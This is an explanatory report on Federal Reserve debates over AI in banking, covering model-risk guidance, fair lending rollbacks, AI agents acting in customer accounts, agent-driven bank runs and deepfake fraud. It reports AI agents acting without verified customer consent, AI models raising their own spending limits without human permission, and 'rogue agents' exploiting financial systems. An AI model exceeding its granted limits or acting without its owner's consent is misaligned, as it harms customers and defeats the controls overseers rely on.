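The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. In a footnote, the agencies call them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls through its own risk management. Other kinds of AI remain covered. If the bakery's bank were large, the guidance would therefore apply if it used a conventional machine-learning score, but not if it switched to a language model, which is less predictable.

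American Banker's *Regulators' Guidance on Model Risk Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* objects that bankers must now resolve the hardest AI questions themselves. This gap in the guidance may be temporary. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* reports that the agencies plan to ask the public for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

Randall Guynn, the director of the Federal Reserve's supervision division, signed the Fed's letter, which records no vote by Barr or any other governor. Barr's view of it therefore has to be inferred. He had asked for updated standards in 2025, so he presumably wanted SR 11-7 changed. But two days before the letter came out, he told the NCRC audience that regulators must ensure "really strong model risk management" at banks as they adopt AI. The new guidance does little toward that because it excludes generative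 AI. Barr did not mention the guidance in a June 6 speech that listed ways the Fed was weakening supervision.

### Bowman's case for flexibility

Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as Vice Chair for Supervision, defended the exclusion in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (Bowman, 2026), a speech she gave on April 27 and published on May 1. She said supervisors had gradually applied the old guidance to things it was never meant for. She added that new technologies might need a different approach and that other risk-management practices could govern them in the meantime. She also called the third-party guidance "vague in its scope and application" and said the Fed was working to simplify it.

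Bowman's argument is strongest for ordinary tools at small banks. A community bank might want a language model to summarize complaint letters. If an examiner treats that tool like a credit model, the bank has to pay for validation and documentation that cost nearly as much for 10 users as for 10,000. It may go without the tool, while a large competitor can absorb the expense. Bowman would instead ask whether the AI does important work, how many employees can use it and whether it directly affects customers. Her approach also allows for rapid change. She cited Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software, as evidence that capabilities were arriving earlier than many people had expected.

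Excessive caution can also hurt borrowers. *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion* (Bowman, 2026), a speech given on July 14, argues that AI could help banks lend to people who have little or no credit history but enough cash flow to repay. It says regulators should set clear expectations and "not micromanage", because banks know their customers better than regulators do. Barr's account partly supports this argument. He had named regulation among the reasons for slow adoption, and he told NCRC that generative AI might let banks serve people they had previously considered unprofitable.

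Barr and Bowman both want banks to adopt AI, see promise in cash-flow data, and want regulators to keep learning. Bowman accepts that credit decisions raise more substantial legal difficulties than other uses, and she too speaks of "appropriate guardrails".

Barr and Bowman disagree about how early supervisors should step in. Bowman wants supervisors to focus on material financial risks, the kind that cause banks to fail. In *Deregulating in a Financial Boom* (Barr, 2026), his June speech, Barr called risk management "a key indicator of future risk" and objected to giving it less weight. He said that by the end of 2025 the number of "matters requiring attention", formal notices requiring a bank to fix a problem, had fallen to about half its 2024 level at the largest banks. The Fed was also cutting back on reviews that compare practices across banks. These reviews are one of the few ways an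 examiner might notice that many banks depend on the same AI model.

An unfair credit model is the hard case for Bowman, because a bank can wrongly reject thousands of applicants without coming close to failing. She recommends "appropriate enhancements and controls" for each use of AI, but banks now have less official guidance on what those are for a language model. Barr's test at least lists the qualities to look for, but it sets no thresholds, so a bank and its examiner could still disagree about whether a model passes. Neither offered evidence on how much lending generative AI has added or how many borrowers it has harmed. There may be little evidence yet, because Barr said in April that banks had been "very cautious" about using anything beyond traditional machine learning for consumer decisions.

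### Judging products by their results

In *Measuring Financial Health* (Barr, 2026), a speech in Atlanta on May 20, Barr discussed what happens to customers after they get a financial product. About 96% of American adults have a bank account, but only about 31% report feeling financially healthy. AI makes it cheaper to analyze account data and find out whether a product helps. A bank that offers small short-term loans can check whether borrowers later build savings and overdraw less often, or warn customers before they overdraw.

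One of Barr's examples also applies to lending models. Some firms had added features that prompt customers to move small amounts into savings. Saving typically rose among customers with low balances but sometimes fell among those with larger ones. An average across all customers could have hidden this harm, which the firms found only by comparing results between groups.

Barr's conditions for this measurement were that customers should know and control who receives their data, for how long and for what purpose, and that the law should still protect them from hidden fees and predatory loans. These conditions matter more as the analysis improves, because a bank that can identify a customer about to run short of money can offer either help or an expensive loan.

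He had less to say about credit on July 14, when he and Bowman both addressed the Fed's financial inclusion conference, she by video. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards or Drive Income and Wealth* (Barr, 2026), he mainly discussed jobs and the market power of AI companies. AI could raise the productivity of less experienced workers and make it easier to start a business, or it could eliminate jobs and enrich the owners of a few firms. In a Fed survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, against 10% of those with a high school education or less. These effects bear on lending indirectly, because if AI lowers some people's earnings, even an unbiased credit model will reject more of them, and no fair lending rule would change that.

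### The retreat from disparate impact

The disparate impact test is also based on comparing results between groups. Barr had relied on the test in 2023 as a check on AI in lending, but most federal bank regulators abandoned it over the next three years.

President Trump ordered the change by executive order on April 23, 2025. The OCC told its examiners on July 14 to stop looking for disparate impact, and the FDIC followed on August 29, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FDIC Updates Consumer Compliance Examination Manual to Eliminate Disparate Impact Analysis* (2025). The credit union regulator did the same on September 4, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee.

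The Fed had not announced a similar step when Laura Alix wrote *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance* (Alix). At a webinar in December 2025, the Fed said its examiners were still looking for redlining and pricing disparities, according to Cooley's *Key Fair Lending Updates From the Fed's 2025 Interagency Webinar*. This leaves open whether they were still using the disparate impact test, since pricing disparities can also be evidence of intentional discrimination. Barr, by then the governor who oversees the Fed's consumer protection work, told NCRC that he had instructed staff, "Steady as she goes."

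The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then changed the underlying rule, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for banks and other lenders. Its final rule of April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21, states that the act does not recognize disparate impact. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special purpose credit programs, which lenders use to reach groups they have underserved. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

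The act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits, and the CFPB concluded that these words do not refer to an action's effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*. A week before publication, Barr defended the disparate impact test by pointing out that the Fed allowed it when it wrote the original regulations, and that the CFPB kept that reading when it took over in 2011. He added that the test leaves banks room to run their businesses. That flexibility is a good reason to want the test, but the test's long use does not prove that Congress put it in the statute.

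If the invented bank whose model marked down applicants from certain districts makes car loans, a federal examiner now needs evidence that someone meant to discriminate. There may be no such evidence if an AI model picked up the pattern from old data, because nobody chose it. If the bank makes mortgages, the Fair Housing Act also applies, and the CFPB's rule leaves that law unchanged. But federal enforcement still looks unlikely. According to NCRC's president, the assistant secretary for fair housing told the same conference, a day before Barr spoke, that discrimination has to be intentional to be a problem.

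New York's financial regulator reminded its lenders on April 22 that state law still prohibits disparate impact, according to WBK's *State Regulatory Developments*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs may still try to bring disparate-impact claims under the federal act.

The retreat also weakens Barr's plan for fintechs. He told NCRC that the CFPB is the only federal agency able to supervise nonbank lenders, and that fair competition with banks requires "a strong partner" at the agency. By the spring of 2026, the CFPB had dropped disparate impact from its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable. A fintech that lends without a bank partner therefore does not have to meet a bank's demands, and no federal supervisor checks its results for disparate impact.

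Courts may still restore the test. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued the CFPB in Washington on May 27, 2026, but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Briefing runs until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed a separate suit in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the Washington case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority there may well side with the CFPB.

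## AI agents, bank runs and cyberattacks: the speech of November 2026

Until late 2026, Barr had mostly discussed AI that banks, fintechs or traders use. On November 16, at an academic conference on AI in finance in Milan, he turned to AI agents that act for a bank's customers. The speech, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (Barr, 2026), was his fourth entirely about AI in a year. He was again giving his own views, and he announced no rule. He warned that some agents may be acting in accounts without the customer's permission, and that agents with full permission could drain a bank's deposits by doing what customers want.

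### Agents that banks cannot identify

Barr said major banks have found AI agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts. The banks could not verify that the agents were authentic, that the customers had consented or that the actions matched the customers' instructions, according to *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026).

Suppose an agent logs in with a customer's password and orders a transfer of $2,000 to another bank. The agent may be working for a thief who stole the password. Or it may be the customer's own agent, making the transfer she asked for. She may instead have asked it only to compare interest rates, or she may have told it to move $200 and it made a mistake. The bank receives the same login and the same order in all four cases.

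A password or a code sent to a phone can't show whether a customer or her AI agent is acting, because she can give both to the agent. Fraud software that looks for robotic behavior may also flag honest agents, since they behave like robots too. Two industry leaders said at a banking conference in June that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer, according to *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026).

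Barr did not name the banks or say how many accounts were involved. Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) points out that an attempt is not a completed transfer, and that a bank's failure to verify consent doesn't prove the customer withheld it. So there is good reason to think the problem exists, but no public evidence of how large it is or whether anyone has lost money.

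### How agents could speed up a run

A bank lends or invests most of its deposits, so it cannot repay everyone at once. If depositors expect others to withdraw their money, each has a reason to withdraw first, even if the bank is sound. Barr said that AI agents could instantly detect "yield differentials or stability signals" and move money by themselves, so that a run might unfold in minutes and overwhelm both the bank and its regulators.

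A yield differential is a better interest rate elsewhere. The bank can respond by raising its own rate, although agents watching for signs of trouble might treat a sudden increase as one. A stability signal could be a falling share price or a rumor, and a higher rate won't keep depositors who expect to lose their money.

The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) had already described tools that would reallocate deposits automatically by criteria the customer sets, such as interest, perceived safety or diversification. Diversification could make runs less likely. US deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so an agent could spread a company's $10 million over 40 banks, which few finance managers would do by hand, and leave the company with little reason to flee any of them.

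The usual comparison is with Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. It lost $42 billion of deposits, about a quarter of the total, in a single day, according to Datos Insights' *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking's Trust Infrastructure*. Barr led the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published that April. According to the review, managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, but regulators closed the bank first. Its deposits were 94% uninsured, and many of its depositors were technology companies whose investors knew one another. They withdrew their money using phones and ordinary online banking.

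At a House hearing on June 4, 2026, Representative Bill Foster told the banking regulators that the same failure could have taken seconds instead of hours with AI agents, according to Banking Dive. He said the regulators were not ready and should make a plan.

### The same withdrawals at two speeds

A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of deposits and $20 billion of ready cash. Agents withdraw $30 billion at a steady pace, either over two days or in ten minutes.

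| | Over two days | In ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average outflow | $625 million an hour | $3 billion a minute |
| Cash runs out after | 32 hours | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| Withdrawals the cash cannot cover | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The bank also owns $30 billion of government bonds and can borrow against them from the Federal Reserve, but arranging the loan takes four hours. In the two-day run, it gets the missing $10 billion more than a day before it needs the money. In the ten-minute run, the bank is just as solvent but stops paying customers for nearly four hours, and news of this probably brings more withdrawals.

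If the bank has pledged the bonds in advance and can draw the loan within five minutes, it survives the fast run too. The Fed's review found that Silicon Valley Bank had not made adequate arrangements of this kind. A shortage of cash can weaken a sound bank. If it has to sell bonds quickly at a 5% discount, it must sell about $10.5 billion of them to raise $10 billion, and the loss of roughly $500 million comes out of its capital.

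The main US liquidity rule for large banks might not reveal the problem. It requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress, and counts government bonds much like cash. The invented bank could meet this requirement and still run out of money before its managers had joined a conference call.

The example leaves out the limits of the bank's own computers, which may not be able to send $3 billion a minute. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, included such a limit in a simulation with language models as the depositors. The simulated banks pay from cash first and then sell assets at a discount. Slow processing gives a bank more time, though depositors waiting in a queue may become more frightened.

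### How likely is it?

Six weeks before Barr spoke, experts told American Banker that technical hurdles and depositor inertia make it unlikely that an agent such as Meta's Muse will sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon (Crosman, 2026, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*).

This is persuasive in the case of households. Many people leave savings in accounts that pay almost nothing, and an agent can move their money only after they connect it to the bank and tell it to. But agents are already handling money. Major banks find them trying to act in retail accounts, and Charles reports that AI bots have made more than 138 million transactions through a payment system from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Neither fact shows how many households would let an agent move their savings. If agents withdrew $5,000 per customer, they would have to act for 6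 million customers of the same bank to withdraw $30 billion.

But 3,000 companies could withdraw the same sum at $10 million each, and their finance departments have both the incentive and the staff to set up agents. An essay in Fintech Takes predicts that firms will hand their cash management to AI, with people stepping in only when necessary. The run on Silicon Valley Bank was mostly by business customers, so household inertia offers only limited protection against another run.

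Banks were also less exposed than before that failure. In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Fed rated funding risks as moderate and found that banks relied much less on the deposits most likely to run than they had at the 2022 peak, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*. A fast run on one bank with many large uninsured depositors therefore seems more plausible in the near term than AI agents draining deposits from banks generally, though Barr gave no probability for either.

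### What the safeguards would stop

Barr called for strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions, technical controls on what agents can do, and "both rules- and values-based constraints". He proposed these measures in response to the problem of unverified agents, and they address it much better than they address bank runs.

Strict authentication would let the bank establish which agent is calling and for whom. This would stop many impostors, but not an authentic agent that misunderstands its owner.

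Requiring consent for each action would address the case of the agent that was asked to compare rates and instead moved $2,000. It would also slow a run to human speed, because thousands of people would have to approve their transfers. But customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a day without AI agents. The safeguard also depends on what counts as consent. If a company can approve in advance an instruction to withdraw its deposits whenever the bank's share price falls by 20%, the agent can move the money without waiting for further approval.

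Technical limits might let an agent read balances but not make transfers, or cap the amount it can move. The bank has to enforce the cap itself, because an agent may be able to raise it. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models were able to raise their own spending limits on digital wallets from Circle, a cryptocurrency company, without human permission. A cap for each customer would prevent large thefts, but 3,000 companies could still move their deposits out at the same time without exceeding their caps.

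Barr's phrase about rules and values is the least specific. A rule might forbid an agent to pay a new recipient without asking. A values-based constraint presumably means training the agent to act honestly and in its owner's interest, even in situations no rule anticipated. That could prevent some foolish transfers. In a run, though, the owner's interest is to withdraw early, so an agent that serves that interest makes the run worse. An agent that left the money in the bank to protect the banking system would be putting its owner's money at risk.

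In June 2026 Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England suggested something closer to a system-wide remedy. She said authorities should consider "circuit breakers" or kill switches for autonomous agents whose correlated behavior might amplify market volatility, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *BoE*. She was talking about markets, but the idea could apply to deposits. If the invented bank limited all transfers by agents to $1 billion an hour, the run would take 30 hours, and the four-hour loan would arrive in time. But a company might be unable to pay its staff that day. Depositors who knew about the limit would also have a reason to withdraw their money before it took effect, or to log in and move it themselves.

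### Deepfakes and cyberattacks

Barr also warned in Milan that criminals using AI, or rogue agents acting alone, could exploit weaknesses in the financial system, Reuters reported. He had described one kind of attack in detail at the New York Fed on April 17, 2025. *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity* (Barr, 2025) explains how criminals steal using deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of a person's voice or image.

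A model can imitate someone's tone and phrasing from a short recording. For video, Barr described two competing models that improve each other, one generating fakes and the other trying to spot them. A criminal then contacts a relative, an employee or a bank, posing as the person imitated. In 2024, a fake chief financial officer on a video call reportedly persuaded an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer $25 million. A similar attempt at Ferrari, which copied the chief executive's southern Italian accent, failed when the targeted executive asked a question that only the real chief executive could answer.

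Barr said that deepfake attacks had risen twentyfold in three years. His source was a press release from Signicat, a company that sells identity checks, so the figure is weaker evidence than the cases. He also cited estimates that cyber incidents cost between 1% and 10% of world GDP, a range too wide to guide policy.

His best argument was that a fraudster can fail thousands of times and still profit, while a bank may lose heavily from a single failure. If a gang makes 10,000 fake calls at $1 each, and one in 1,000 brings in $5,000, it spends $10,000 and collects $50,000. If better checks reduce its success to one call in 10,000, it collects only $5,000 and loses money. At the original success rate, it would also lose money if each call cost $6. Barr wanted stronger checks at banks, and he wanted to make attacks more expensive through law enforcement, heavier penalties and shared fraud data.

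He noted that a bank can check the recipient of a payment as well as the sender. This helps because even a perfect imitation of the customer doesn't make the thief's account look less suspicious. He recommended facial recognition, voice analysis and "behavioral biometrics", which identify people by habits such as how they type, though he acknowledged that voice checks may become vulnerable. He also said that customers should "expect and appreciate a little friction". But people use agents to avoid friction, and an agent doesn't type like its owner, so some of the defenses he proposed in 2025 will be harder to use with customers who rely on the agents he discussed in 2026.

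A cyberattack could also start a run. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* describes a run that begins with stolen accounts or false balances. Worried customers withdraw their money, and automated tools react to the alerts without calling the bank to check. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, wrote that frontier AI could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and undermine confidence across markets, especially because so many firms share a few suppliers (Euronews, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, 2026).

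### The debt behind the AI boom

AI could also hurt banks if it earns less than investors expect. In Milan, Barr compared the debt financing AI infrastructure with the telecom boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to EconoTimes. Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, and many defaulted when demand grew more slowly than they had planned for, even though the technology worked and people eventually used the cable.

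The Fed's report of November 13 makes the same comparison and adds that AI investment may soon exceed the telecom boom's. 樊 reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October, against $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of bonds from financially strong companies outside finance, up from less than 6%. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to these businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That total includes utilities and large technology firms, many of which could repay their loans even if AI disappointed.

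Other obligations are harder to see. Leases that have not started, guarantees and similar commitments may exceed $3 trillion, according to 信報's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that these commitments have grown faster than debt at seven large companies.

Some of these commitments are circular. A chip designer buys shares in a small data-center company and guarantees part of the resale value of its chips. The data-center company uses the guarantee to borrow money for the designer's chips. If demand for computing falls, the designer simultaneously loses sales, takes a loss on its shares in the customer, and has to pay on the guarantee. In its report, the Fed says rich technology companies could absorb the losses and protect the rest of the system, but warns that those companies may have far more at stake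 than their balance sheets show.

A year before Barr's telecom comparison, Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson compared the AI boom with the technology boom of the late 1990s in *AI, the economy, and financial stability* (Jefferson, 2025), a speech in Cleveland on November 21, 2025. He drew on the Fed's latest stability report, which presented AI chiefly as a possible cause of a fall in asset prices (Federal Reserve, *November 2025 Financial Stability Report Overview*, 2025). Borrowing has since become more important. Until 2026, strong cash flow had let the biggest technology companies build with less debt. Shareholders are the first to bear losses on shares, but losses on debt can spread to banks, insurers and funds, some of which have also borrowed. Barr's comparison therefore fits 2026 better than it would have fitted 2025.

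### The survey behind the 87%

Three days before Barr's speech, the Fed published a survey in which 87% of its market contacts named AI as a salient risk to financial stability. The figure was 50% in the spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026), and 30% in the November 2025 report, according to WICPA's *Fed survey*.

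The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* explains that staff want to know which events would worry people most if they occurred. A contact can name an AI-driven crash whether they think it very unlikely but disastrous or expect it next month, so the survey's 87% figure is not an estimate of the chance that any event will happen.

The contacts worried about cyberattacks, complex financing and the possibility that disappointing AI profits would pull down the stock market. Those concerns support parts of Barr's speech, but coverage of the survey doesn't mention customers' AI agents starting a bank run. The Fed collected the answers in September and October, before Barr raised that subject in Milan.

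The sample is small. The November 2025 report drew on a survey of 23 professionals, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025), so 30% meant about seven people. The 2026 percentages would fit a group of the same size, in which 87% is 20 people. That rise is still large, and the respondents follow markets for a living. But they are not a random sample of the financial industry, and many of them read the same news about AI.
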